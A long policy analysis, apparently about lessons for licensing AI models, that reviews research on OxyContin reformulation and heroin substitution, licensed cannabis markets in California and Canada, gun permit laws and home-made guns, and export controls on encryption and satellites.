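The main rival explanation is Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and dispensed opioids on site. Florida received a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments in 2009, and buyers drove there from as far away as Ohio and Michigan. Most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, too late to explain a break in September 2010. When Alpert and colleagues left Florida out, their estimate rose slightly. Evans and colleagues calculate that the closures could account for at most 25% of the rise in heroin deaths, even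 in the states that had relied on the clinics. Alpert and colleagues also found that misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the increase once they controlled for OxyContin misuse, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to a policy aimed at all opioids.

On total overdose deaths, they found no net reduction, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest change in either direction.

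### A second legal pill, and the longer run

Besides heroin, OxyContin users switched to Opana ER, another high-dose painkiller that they could crush. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023) tracked its shipments in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after August 2010, offsetting about 41% of the decline in OxyContin. Its manufacturer reformulated it too in February 2012, and the states that had used it most then had a second wave of heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that growth in heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have been up to 33% lower if Opana ER had not been available as an intermediate step. Many users therefore switched first to another lawful product, and turned to an illegal one only after that product was also reformulated.

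This may help to explain why one study seems to contradict the earlier ones. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, examined 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia and compared possible starting dates for the shift from prescription to illegal opioids. The third quarter of 2011, when shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone tablets peaked, fitted better than the release of the new OxyContin a year earlier. They also note that most of the opioid tablets shipped to the state were not OxyContin.

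But West Virginia was one of the states where Opana ER replaced OxyContin almost one for one, according to Graham and colleagues, so we would expect a delay there if their account is right. The shipment data that Lundstrom and colleagues used did not cover Opana ER, whose active ingredient is a different opioid. Their result weakens the claim that one product explains the whole heroin epidemic, but it is still a case of people turning to illegal drugs as the legal supply shrank.

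Evans and colleagues hoped the new pill would do more good over time because fewer people would become addicted, though they roughly estimated the long-run benefit at only 120 fewer deaths a year. But Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation "stimulated illicit drug markets to grow and evolve". Graham and colleagues, reviewing this and other work, list more injecting, more blood-borne disease and eventually large increases in overall opioid deaths as fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, entered the heroin supply. By then, the extra heroin users had given dealers a bigger market.

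### Licensed cannabis in California and Canada

Californians consumed about 3.8 million pounds of cannabis in 2024, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market 2024 Report*. Licensed growers produced 1.4 million pounds, which the department treats as licensed consumption, and unlicensed sellers supplied the other 2.4 million. The department rounds the licensed share to 40%. That share was 33% in 2019 and has been about 40% since 2021.

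The licensed figure is an estimate in "flower-equivalents", which converts oils and other products into the weight of dried flower needed to make them. The unlicensed figure is estimated total consumption minus the licensed figure, so any error in the total causes an equal error in the unlicensed figure. Some licensed cannabis also ends up in the illegal market, which would make the true licensed share a little lower.

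*Transitions to legal cannabis markets* (Hammond, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much Canadian cannabis users spent at legal and illegal sources. It combines the number of users from a national health survey with the spending that 5,656 users reported in a second survey. In the year to September 2022, legal sources received $5.23 billion of the $6.72 billion spent, or 78%. The legal total agreed with the government's record of retail sales to within two percentage points, but no such record exists for illegal sales. If people underreport what they buy illegally, 78% is too high.

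A share of spending and a share of weight can differ a great deal, because licensed cannabis usually costs more. The conversion depends on the price gap:

| Licensed price relative to unlicensed | Canada, share by weight | California, share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 78% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 70% | 50% |
| Twice | 64% | 57% |

If licensed cannabis cost twice as much as illegal cannabis in both places, Canada's lead would still be 21 percentage points of spending, rather than the 38 that the published figures suggest. Canada's share by weight would be as low as 40% only if licensed cannabis there cost more than five times as much as illegal cannabis.

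### Why California's licensed share stalled

Licensed businesses in California often blame tax. In 2022 the state suspended a cultivation tax of $161 per pound of flower, about a fifth of the average wholesale value of licensed cannabis in 2024, which was roughly $720 a pound. The licensed share of consumption did not change. The tax may still have mattered a little, since wholesale prices were collapsing at the same time and unlicensed growers could cut their prices to match. But if tax were the main obstacle, removing so much of it should have had some visible effect.

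Local governments add their own charges. San Francisco's tax on revenue can be as low as 1%, while Santa Cruz and some other counties charge 7% to 10%. The California Department of Cannabis Control also lists fees and compliance costs among the reasons that licensed cannabis is expensive to produce.

Savings on the farm have not fully reached shoppers. The markup between wholesale and retail rose from 3.1 at the start of 2020 to 3.9 in the middle of 2024. A shortage of shops could explain this, because a shop with few competitors has little reason to pass on lower costs. California lets cities and counties refuse cannabis shops, and the department argues that fewer local restrictions would bring more shops and more customers to the licensed market. Higher rents or wages could also have raised the markup, so the increase is only suggestive evidence that a shortage of shops is keeping retail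 prices up.

Canada provides better evidence on access. In the first year after legalisation, licensed retailers sold only about 25% of the country's dried flower, according to *Legal sourcing of ten cannabis products in the Canadian cannabis market, 2019–2021*. The share was 70% in Prince Edward Island and 13% in Ontario. The same federal law sets the rules for production in every province, so the burden on growers cannot explain a gap that large. Each province designs its own retail system, and Ontario started with a single government website and no physical shops. Prince Edward Island is also tiny, so a few shops could serve most of its people. Nobody has separated the effect of shops from the effect of provincial prices in these figures, but access to a legal seller is the most likely explanation.

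Canada's first legal shops also had little to sell besides dried flower and some oils. Edibles and extracts did not reach legal shops until December 2019, and anyone who wanted them before then had to buy them illegally or do without.

Enforcement has done little to shrink illegal growing in California. The department's analysis of plants destroyed by the authorities suggests that unlicensed production is about as large as it was before legalisation. Licence fees also fund the department's enforcement, so while raids make illegal growing more expensive, the fees that pay for them make it more expensive for producers to stay legal. The department calls this a paradox and wants another source of funding.

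Unlicensed farms in California grow an estimated 11.4 million pounds of cannabis a year, almost five times what Californians buy from unlicensed sellers. The other nine million pounds must be exported to other states, stored or seized by police. Licensed growers cannot legally sell across state lines, so they have no access to this larger market, and they account for only 11% of the state's production. Exports don't directly explain why Californians buy so much unlicensed cannabis, but they keep a large illegal industry in business, with plenty of surplus to sell within the state. Canada legalised cannabis in every province at once, so its growers have no neighbouring province where the drug is still banned.

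### Does prohibition make drugs stronger?

According to the "iron law of prohibition", the harder a government cracks down on a drug, the stronger the drug becomes. If that were true of restricted goods in general, a strict rule could make the unregulated part of a market more dangerous as well as larger.

Supporters usually explain it by the Alchian–Allen effect, named after the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen. When the same fixed cost is added to a cheap and an expensive version of a product, the expensive version becomes cheaper relative to the other. Suppose that in a legal market, a parcel containing one dose of a weak drug costs 10, and a parcel containing two and a half doses of a strong drug costs 30. A weak dose then costs 10 and a strong one 12. If smuggling adds 60 to the cost of each parcel, the parcels cost 70 and 90, so a weak dose costs 70 and a strong one 36. Buyers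 who slightly preferred the weak drug on price now have a large incentive to choose the strong one.

The result depends on smuggling adding the same cost to every parcel. If it instead tripled the cost of each parcel, a weak dose would cost 30 and a strong one 36, and the weak drug would still be cheaper. Real smuggling involves both kinds of cost. Hiding a parcel costs about the same whatever its strength, while the loss if it is confiscated depends on its value. A government can also weaken the effect by basing penalties on the number of doses rather than the weight.

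The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that real drug markets follow it is mixed. The move from OxyContin to heroin and then to fentanyl, which is about 50 times stronger than heroin, seems to fit, but reformulating OxyContin made one legal pill less attractive without making smuggling more expensive. Heroin was also getting cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a pure gram cost over $3,000 in 1981 and under $500 by 2012. Evans and colleagues describe Mexican suppliers competing for customers by offering better quality, so competition could have made heroin purer even without enforcement.

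More recent evidence suggests that supply restrictions may instead make illegal drugs weaker. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* re-examines a claim by Vangelov and colleagues that action by the Chinese government caused a fentanyl shortage in 2023. The purity of fentanyl powder appeared to fall from about 25% to 11% by the end of 2024, so if there was a shortage, it coincided with weaker drugs. In Chicago, *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* recorded a similar decline among patients entering treatment between 2023 and 2025. The Alchian–Allen effect does not account for dealers diluting their supply when they run short. The shortage is disputed, partly because overdose deaths in some states had peaked as early as 2021.

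People sometimes treat Oregon's removal of criminal penalties for drug possession as a test of what happens when a state loosens its drug laws. Fentanyl spread there afterwards, but it also spread through the four neighbouring states in the same period, and *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* concludes that it would probably have arrived anyway. Selling drugs remained illegal, so smugglers had the same reasons as before to prefer a compact product.

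Demand for strong products can grow in legal markets too. In California, quarterly sales of packaged cannabis flower fell from $615 million to $391 million between 2021 and 2024, while sales of vape products, which typically contain concentrated extracts, rose from $309 million to $354 million. Falling prices explain some of the drop in flower sales, but prohibition cannot explain why vape sales grew in licensed shops. The Alchian–Allen effect is probably one influence on the strength of illegal drugs, but "iron law" overstates it.

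### When buyers left and when they came back

Restricting OxyContin shifted the most deaths to other drugs where a close substitute was already on sale nearby. The shift also happened partly because the restriction covered only one product. Producers can get around similarly narrow controls, and Alpert and colleagues cite research on methamphetamine in which controls on particular ingredients raised prices only briefly because manufacturers switched to uncontrolled ones. Alpert and colleagues suggest restricting a drug and its substitutes together, and treating more people for addiction, which reduces demand for all of them.

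Timing also mattered. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, some states already had "triplicate" programmes, which tracked each prescription from the doctor to the pharmacy and on to a state agency. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* reports that Purdue decided to promote the drug only to doctors in other states, and that the resulting difference in supply lasted for years. The triplicate rules were in force before anyone depended on OxyContin, so there were no existing users to push towards heroin, whereas by 2010 there were hundreds of thousands.

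An AI licence could resemble either case. If it removed features from models that people already used every day, many users would look for a replacement, and they could often find a lawful one. If it applied only to abilities that no public model yet had, it would displace no established users. Addiction limits the comparison, because someone in withdrawal will accept a far worse substitute than a programmer who has lost a favourite tool would.

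Buyers in Canada moved to legal sellers over about four years, as legal shops began to stock the products that illegal dealers already sold. In California, the licensed share of the market stopped rising after 2021, even though licensed prices fell. Licensed sellers there have also faced competition from lawful intoxicating hemp products, which are cheaper because they face fewer rules. The governor ordered a ban on hemp products with any detectable THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, outside licensed cannabis businesses. The California Department of Cannabis Control expects some hemp customers to move to the licensed market, but the others can still buy from illegal sellers.

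## Firearms: licensed dealers, second-hand sales and home-made guns

Drug dealers need a constant supply because users consume what they buy, but a gun can last for decades. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) reports that Americans privately owned between 200 and 250 million guns in the mid-2000s. American factories have added many millions since, with production peaking at 14.6 million in 2021, according to a government report cited in RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes*. Licensing may still be useful despite this large stock of unregulated goods. In the two states that economists and public health researchers have studied most, gun killings seem to have been lower when buyers needed a licence.

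### How guns leave the licensed market

Since 1968, federal law has required a licence from anyone "engaged in the business" of selling guns. Since 1994, licensed dealers have also had to check that a buyer is not barred from owning one, for example because of a serious criminal conviction. The check usually takes minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that the dealer can go ahead with the sale if the authorities have not finished the check after three business days. A slow regulator therefore cannot block a buyer by failing to answer.

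Private owners who occasionally sell a gun need no federal licence and do not have to run a background check. They break federal law only if they knowingly sell to someone barred from having one. Cook and colleagues estimate that there are two to three million second-hand sales a year. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* cites survey estimates suggesting that people get 28% to 43% of their guns from sources other than licensed dealers. Fewer than half the states have laws extending background checks to most private handgun sales.

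A barred buyer can therefore look for a private seller who asks no questions, or have someone with a clean record buy the gun for them, which is called a straw purchase. Thieves also take more than 500,000 guns a year. That is only about one in every 400 to 500 privately owned guns, but it is large compared with the number criminals need. Friends and relatives also lend each other guns, and some people who buy guns legally later commit crimes with them.

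Few criminals buy guns directly from a licensed dealer, so dealer licensing mostly controls a gun's first sale. The protection it gives depends on how easily the gun can change hands afterwards.

### Chicago's underground market

The common view was that guns could change hands very easily. In 1992 a Chicago gang member told a reporter that buying one was like going to a drive-through restaurant. Cook and colleagues tested this view in a poor area of Chicago's South Side with about 48,000 residents and a homicide rate six times the national one. The city had banned most handguns in 1982 and had almost no gun shops.

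One of the four authors, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, interviewed more than 500 people there, including gang leaders, thieves, prostitutes, 12 gun suppliers and 11 brokers who arranged sales. The team compared their accounts with police records and a survey of 1,194 people arrested in the city.

Brokers sold most of their guns for $150 to $350. These were usually cheap pistols, of brands that sold legally online for $50 to $100. The markup on ammunition was much larger. One young man paid $50 for ten bullets, about 50 times the legal price, at which $50 bought a box of 500. The arrest survey suggests a smaller markup on guns. The median price was $150 for all buyers and $100 for adult men. Cook and colleagues treat the two sources as consistent, but the survey figures are near the bottom of the brokers' range.

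Time and risk were bigger obstacles than money. Brokers charged $30 to $50 for each sale, and 30% to 40% of their attempts failed. Some failed because the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on a meeting place, or the broker suspected that the customer was a police officer. Only one of 17 regular thieves reported being able to find a gun in under a week. In the arrest survey, 61% of those who had never owned a gun but might want one expected to need more than a week to get one.

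Cook and colleagues blame the combination of illegality and a "thin" market, one with few buyers and sellers. Collectors of antique dolls are also rare, but they can find each other on eBay. Cocaine is illegal, but so many people trade it that buyers know where to go. Gun buyers in Chicago had neither a legal marketplace nor enough sellers to make one easy to find.

The area's gun market was small. Five brokers reported an average of 16 sales each in the previous year, and Cook and colleagues assumed that 34 brokers worked in the area, which gives 544 sales. If brokers handled 80% of suppliers' sales, and suppliers made half of all sales, the total was 544 / 0.8 / 0.5 = 1,360 guns a year. Cocaine sales there probably numbered between 200,000 and a million.

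Guns are harder to find in a thin market, where few people can supply one. Suppose a buyer can safely ask 20 people a week, and each has a 10% chance of being able to supply a gun. The buyer then has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one supplier in a week. If each person's chance falls to 1%, the buyer's weekly chance falls to 18% and the average wait rises to five or six weeks. Some buyers then give up, which makes selling less worthwhile and drives out more sellers. Cook and colleagues take this feedback from a 1982 model by the economist Peter Diamond and think it could multiply the effect of enforcement.

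Drug gangs mostly stayed out of the gun trade, although they were well placed to sell guns because they already knew most of the potential customers. Police who found a gun on a current or former member often went after the whole gang, and a few gun sales were not worth the loss of drug income. Gang leaders rationed guns among younger members and sometimes even told the police about a member who was carrying one without permission. In the economic model's terms, avoidance costs were high, but much of the cost came from the threat to the sellers' other business.

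Chicago's handgun ban probably had little to do with this. Cook and colleagues estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides committed with a gun, which tracks survey measures well. After the ban, this share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which Chicago dominates, but by 8.8 points in neighbouring counties without a ban. Ownership in the city was already low before the ban. Better explanations are that few households had guns to sell or lose, and that the police were unusually keen to find guns, seizing more than 10,000 a year.

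The existing stock of guns therefore matters a great deal. Across the 200 largest American counties, a rise of one percentage point in the ownership measure went with a rise of about a third of a point in the share of homicides committed with guns. When Cook and colleagues followed the same counties over time, the figure fell to 0.16 points, and the link with robberies was too small to distinguish from zero. They do not claim that this proves cause and effect.

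Police traces also show that local rules do not keep out guns from elsewhere. More than half of the traced guns from the study area came from outside Illinois, with Indiana and Mississippi the largest outside sources. Only 2% showed the typical signs of a recent local straw purchase, meaning that a woman had bought the gun in Cook County within the previous three years. Licensed suburban shops were listed in the phone book, but many residents rarely left their few blocks, partly because crossing gang territory was dangerous.

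All of this evidence comes from people Venkatesh could reach in one city, before most of them could have searched for a seller on a smartphone. It shows that a product can be plentiful nationally and still hard for a particular person to buy, but it does not show that determined criminals went without guns.

### Licensing the buyer

A permit-to-purchase law requires people to get a licence from the government, often the local police, before buying a gun. The authority vets the applicant and starts a background check. Connecticut adopted such a law for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed one in 2007, so researchers can study the effects of both adoption and repeal.

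To estimate what would have happened in Connecticut without the law, researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of states that had no such law. They chose the weights so that the average followed Connecticut's gun homicide rate, and other characteristics such as income, as closely as possible before 1995. The estimated effect in a later year t is

effect = Yₜ − (w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ),

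where Yₜ is Connecticut's rate, Y₁ₜ to Yₙₜ are the other states' rates, and the weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. The usual check is to repeat the exercise for each comparison state, pretending that it had passed the law. If many of those imaginary laws seem to have effects as large as the real one, the result may be chance.

The first study of Connecticut's law, published in 2015, estimated that it had cut gun homicides by 40%. Its data stopped in 2005. McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, extended the data to 2017 and estimated a reduction of 28%. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, collected the results for both states:

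| Change in the law | Gun homicide | Gun suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts a permit law (1995) | −40%, later −28% | −15% and −33% |
| Missouri repeals its permit law (2007) | +47% | +16% and +24% |

Critics focused on the 40% figure. Reason magazine pointed out that synthetic Connecticut was 72% Rhode Island, with most of the rest from Maryland. If Rhode Island's gun homicide rate rose by 1 per 100,000 for local reasons, the synthetic rate would rise by 0.72, and Connecticut's law would appear to have prevented 0.72 gun homicides per 100,000 people. Something like this may have happened. In *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, VerBruggen (2015) noticed a "weird crime spike" in Rhode Island and saw little difference between the real Connecticut and the wider group of states without permit laws. An article in The American Conservative added that the spike heavily influenced the result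 because the study ended in 2005.

Another problem for the study is that homicides in New York City fell 54%, from 1,177 in 1995 to 539 in 2005. Connecticut is next door and closely connected to the city, so some of the same causes may have reduced its homicides as well. Rhode Island and Maryland had no comparable fall. The statistician Andrew Gelman was unimpressed by some of the published attacks on the study, but he thought a correspondent who raised this objection had a point (Gelman 2015, *michael lacour in 20 years*).

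These objections weaken the 40% figure but do not show that the law had no effect. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that the 2015 study also included a comparison that did not weight the states, which showed a smaller reduction. The later estimate of 28% covers a much longer period but still depends on finding a good substitute for Connecticut.

Missouri's 47% rise in gun homicides should also be adjusted downward. McCourt and colleagues found that homicides without guns rose by 18.1% after the repeal. Repealing a handgun law should not have caused that, so something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If it raised both kinds of homicide in the same proportion, the repeal itself raised gun homicides by about 25% (1.47 / 1.18 = 1.25).

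This rough correction is close to an estimate made with a different method. In *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) compared the change in Missouri with changes in two groups of states, one with lower gun homicide rates than Missouri's and one with higher. If a recession raises homicide most in places that are already violent, comparing Missouri with the safer states will overstate the harm from the repeal, and comparing it with the more dangerous states will understate it. Under the method's assumptions, the true effect lies between the two estimates.

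The estimates for Missouri were 0.9 and 1.3 extra gun homicides per 100,000 people, or increases of 17% and 27%. In a state of about six million people, that is roughly 55 to 80 more deaths a year. Allowing for chance widens the range to between 11% and 35%. The method cannot remove the effects of other changes specific to Missouri, which expanded the right to use force in self-defence at about the same time. Similar self-defence laws have been followed by more gun homicides in some states, notably Florida, but not in others.

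*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, a broader comparison of American states from 1976 to 2022, found a similar figure. It associated permit laws with 18.3% fewer gun homicides and 15.4% fewer homicides overall. The lower overall number suggests that killers did not simply switch to knives or other weapons.

Across these studies, an effect of 15% to 30% is more believable than one of 40% or more. There is less evidence than one might expect from the number of papers, because the synthetic-control studies of permit laws cover only two states and a small group of academics wrote most of them. Daniel Webster, for instance, co-wrote both of the Missouri homicide estimates above. RAND (2026), in the final scheduled edition of its review of gun research, reports increased confidence that permit laws may reduce homicides.

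Background checks without a permit have a much poorer record. The 1976–2022 comparison found no reduction in gun homicides from laws that only required a check at the point of sale, and McCourt and colleagues found no clear effect in Maryland or Pennsylvania. After states extended checks to private sales, the number of checks rose measurably in Delaware and Oregon but not in Washington State or Colorado. When Washington extended its checks in 2014, gun owners held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital, and many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce its law.

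Nobody has established exactly why permits do better. They may deter straw buyers, who have to apply to the authorities in their own names, which is more daunting than filling in a form at a shop. An honest private seller can also easily ask to see a permit. A permit law does nothing about guns that criminals already have, but it can slow the supply of new ones. About a quarter of the guns that Chicago police seized had first been sold within the previous three years.

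### Guns made at home

A permit or a dealer's check works only if the buyer has to get a finished gun from somebody else. In the 2010s, companies began selling kits of parts that customers could turn into working guns at home. The sellers argued that an unfinished gun was not legally a firearm, so they sold the kits without a licence, a background check or a serial number. People called these guns "ghost guns" because police could not trace them to a first buyer.

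Police forces submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns to the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, for tracing in 2017, 19,273 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the ATF's national trafficking assessment. Some of the increase probably came from better recognition and reporting by police, and home-made guns remained a small minority of traced guns. Even so, the 17-fold rise in six years shows how quickly a new way of making a product can create a gap in a licensing system.

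The ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treats kits and some unfinished parts as firearms if buyers can readily convert them into working guns. Companies that make or sell them commercially need a licence, must put serial numbers on them and, when selling to the public, must check the buyer. The rule did not stop people from making guns for their own use. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, arguing that the 1968 law could never cover such products. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in Bondi v. VanDerStok. It found that the law plainly covered some of these products and left disputes about particular kits for later cases.

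Traces of home-made guns grew by an average of 85% a year between 2017 and 2021, and by 19% a year over the next two years. This slowdown is consistent with the rule having some effect, but the rule took effect only in August 2022, several states had passed their own laws, and police often recover a gun long after somebody buys it. Homicide rates are no better as a test, because murder has been falling across the country for other reasons and, judging by the title of The Reload's *Murder Appears to be Plunging Again in 2026* (2026), seems to be falling again.

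The rule could bring kits back under control because they are physical products sold by companies that the government can find and penalize. Someone who downloads a design and prints the parts at home may never deal with a gun seller. States led by Democrats have begun to regulate the files instead. In 2026 New York banned distributing or possessing digital gun designs, according to The Reload, a newsletter on gun policy.

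Making a gun at home is more like adapting a released AI model than like a company secretly building a frontier one. Hobbyists and small sellers took over the last stage of production, using designs and components that others had developed. The large manufacturers continued to make guns under licence.

### What a gun has that a file lacks

Gun licensing is much easier to enforce because guns are physical objects. Every new owner needs another gun, and each gun the police seize leaves one fewer in circulation. Guns also last, so buyers rarely return to the market and sellers have little chance to build a regular trade. But that durability preserves the unregulated stock, which is why licensing probably works better where few households already own guns.

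Digital files do not become scarce in the same way. Buyers would have struggled to find a gun if the police had put 33 of the 34 brokers in Cook and colleagues' estimate out of business. But if 34 websites offered the same file and the police shut down 33 of them, the last one could still supply everybody, and each person who downloaded the file could pass it on. The same is true of an AI model's weights, which cost almost nothing to copy, so seizing a copy does not reduce the supply unless it is the only one.

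Serial numbers help investigators trace a gun to its first legal sale, though the ATF did so for only 54% of the guns Chicago submitted between 1999 and 2003. A model file can carry a hidden mark that identifies its original recipient, but the mark may be removable, and finding the source of a leak does not recover the leaked copies.

Sellers' fear of their customers was one of the main reasons Chicago's illegal gun market stayed thin. A broker who met a stranger risked robbery or arrest, but someone who posts a file anonymously from another country never has to meet the people who download it. Users may still worry that an unknown file doesn't work or contains malicious software, but a few trusted reviewers can test it for everyone.

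A downloaded file still needs a machine to run it or turn it into an object. New York has started a process that would also regulate the machine, by banning the sale of 3D printers that cannot block gun designs. The hardware or software to do this does not exist yet.

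## Export controls on encryption, satellites and nuclear equipment

Governments have tried for decades to restrict both files and machines through export controls, which let people sell a product at home but require a licence to send it abroad. Many of these products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Encryption software protects bank transfers and the messages of foreign armies. Launching a communications satellite takes much of the same knowledge as building a ballistic missile. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

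Developing encryption, satellites and centrifuges takes far more expertise than growing cannabis or assembling a gun from a kit, so these cases give a better idea of how advanced producers respond when rules become strict.

### How an export licence works

The US Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled dual-use goods, and the State Department keeps the stricter Munitions List for military equipment. An exporter must determine which list covers a product and whether sending it to a particular customer and country requires a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review applications and try to balance security against trade. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so a university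 may need a licence before a foreign student joins a project.

Officials approve a sale to a particular user. Diversion occurs when the goods reach a different user or country, and the officials may never learn of it.

How much a refused export licence hurts the buyer depends on foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers outside the controlling country's reach sell a comparable product. Suppose an American satellite is worth 150 more to a buyer than it costs, and a French one 140 more. If Washington refuses the licence, the buyer chooses the French satellite and loses only 10, while the American company loses the whole sale. If nobody else makes such a satellite, the buyer loses all 150 and goes without the capability, at least until another supplier learns to make one.

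The American space policy of 2006 followed this logic, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) explains. Under the policy, officials were to look favourably on exports of products that were already available worldwide or soon would be. They were to approve only rarely the export of sensitive technology, including anything significantly better than its foreign equivalents. But a control can itself create foreign availability, because a company that could not compete with American products has more reason to enter the market once some customers cannot easily buy them.

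### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An attacker without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many as a 40-bit key.

Until 1996 the Munitions List covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for adding "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain the key. Americans could buy encryption of any strength at home.

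Foreign companies developed more encryption products while the United States restricted exports of its own. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of these used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit American standard.

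Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition, helped pay for the survey by Hoffman and colleagues. A count of products doesn't show how many people bought them. The researchers found the 149 additional products in only three weeks, mostly by searching the web, so some of the increase may reflect better searching.

The case of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is better evidence of substitution. Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so a restriction on one feature had helped a foreign rival win customers for a much larger product.

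Some customers could add strong encryption to their American software instead of replacing it. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that used 128-bit keys to encrypt traffic between a weak export browser and a website. Other companies advertised that they were free of American rules. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and "no backdoors", and said it could export to almost any country.

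Some American producers also found ways around the controls. Hoffman and colleagues report that Sun, RSA and PGP bought expertise abroad and kept it there so they could ship products from countries with looser controls. This was jurisdictional arbitrage by leading developers, though they did it openly and moved only part of their business.

Some foreign companies succeeded for reasons other than the controls. The Israeli company Check Point had the largest share, 23%, of the world market for firewalls, which screen traffic entering a network. It earned 45% of its revenue in the United States, where customers could lawfully buy strong American encryption, so those customers must have had other reasons to choose it. The spread of the internet was also creating demand for security products everywhere. In 1996, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that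 American software still dominated world markets.

People also disagreed about whether foreign encryption was comparable to American encryption. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that called the controls futile, quoted a Commerce Department judgement that American encryption was generally superior. That judgement relied on a classified survey of 28 products from 1994, and officials had blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in the public version. Hoffman and colleagues, who had obtained a number of foreign products, thought average quality was about the same. The 1996 study added that customers could not easily tell how strong a product was, and sometimes chose a foreign one because its label was more impressive.

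Published code made this argument less important. The Cato Institute pointed out that anyone could download the source code for most popular strong encryption algorithms for free from websites outside American jurisdiction. The export rules covered source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book, so supporters of PGP, a popular American encryption program, printed its code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

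Programmers challenged the controls in court as a restriction on free speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

The Clinton administration announced a much looser policy on encryption exports in September 1999 and published the rules on 14 January 2000. The rules still required a review of products before sale and reporting after export, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The government also kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition, industry lobbying and court cases all contributed to the change, and it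 is hard to say which mattered most.

The controls probably weakened the encryption that ordinary people abroad used, because most of them relied on whatever came with their browser. The 1996 study suggested the controls might also have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. But the policy had the least effect on the foreign armies and careful criminals who most worried officials, because they could download stronger encryption.

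### Commercial satellites

The State Department controlled exports of American communications satellites for most of the period after 1976. In 1996 the government moved them to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation without a licence. The Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure, knowledge that could also help its missile programme. Congress responded by returning satellites and their parts to the Munitions List on 15 March 1999.

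Companies could still export satellites, and the State Department refused less than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006. But agreements to give foreign customers technical help took more than three months on average to approve. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over those four years, mainly because of slow processing. This loss equalled about 17% of their actual foreign sales. Compliance cost them about $49 million a year, one twelfth of the reported annual loss in sales. Delay and uncertainty therefore seem to have burdened companies much more than paperwork did.

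European manufacturers offered a way to avoid the delay. From 2002 the French company Alcatel marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", a reference to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern exports of items on the Munitions List. These satellites had no American parts, so they needed no American licence and their owners could launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review.

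Meanwhile, the American share of the market fell, although the size of the fall depends on the measure:

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The revenue figures begin in 1996 and the launch figures in 1994. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, give the fairest comparison because two American companies, Iridium and Globalstar, launched large fleets into lower orbits in the late 1990s, temporarily raising the American share of all launches. Without those fleets, the American share fell by 10 percentage points rather than 19.

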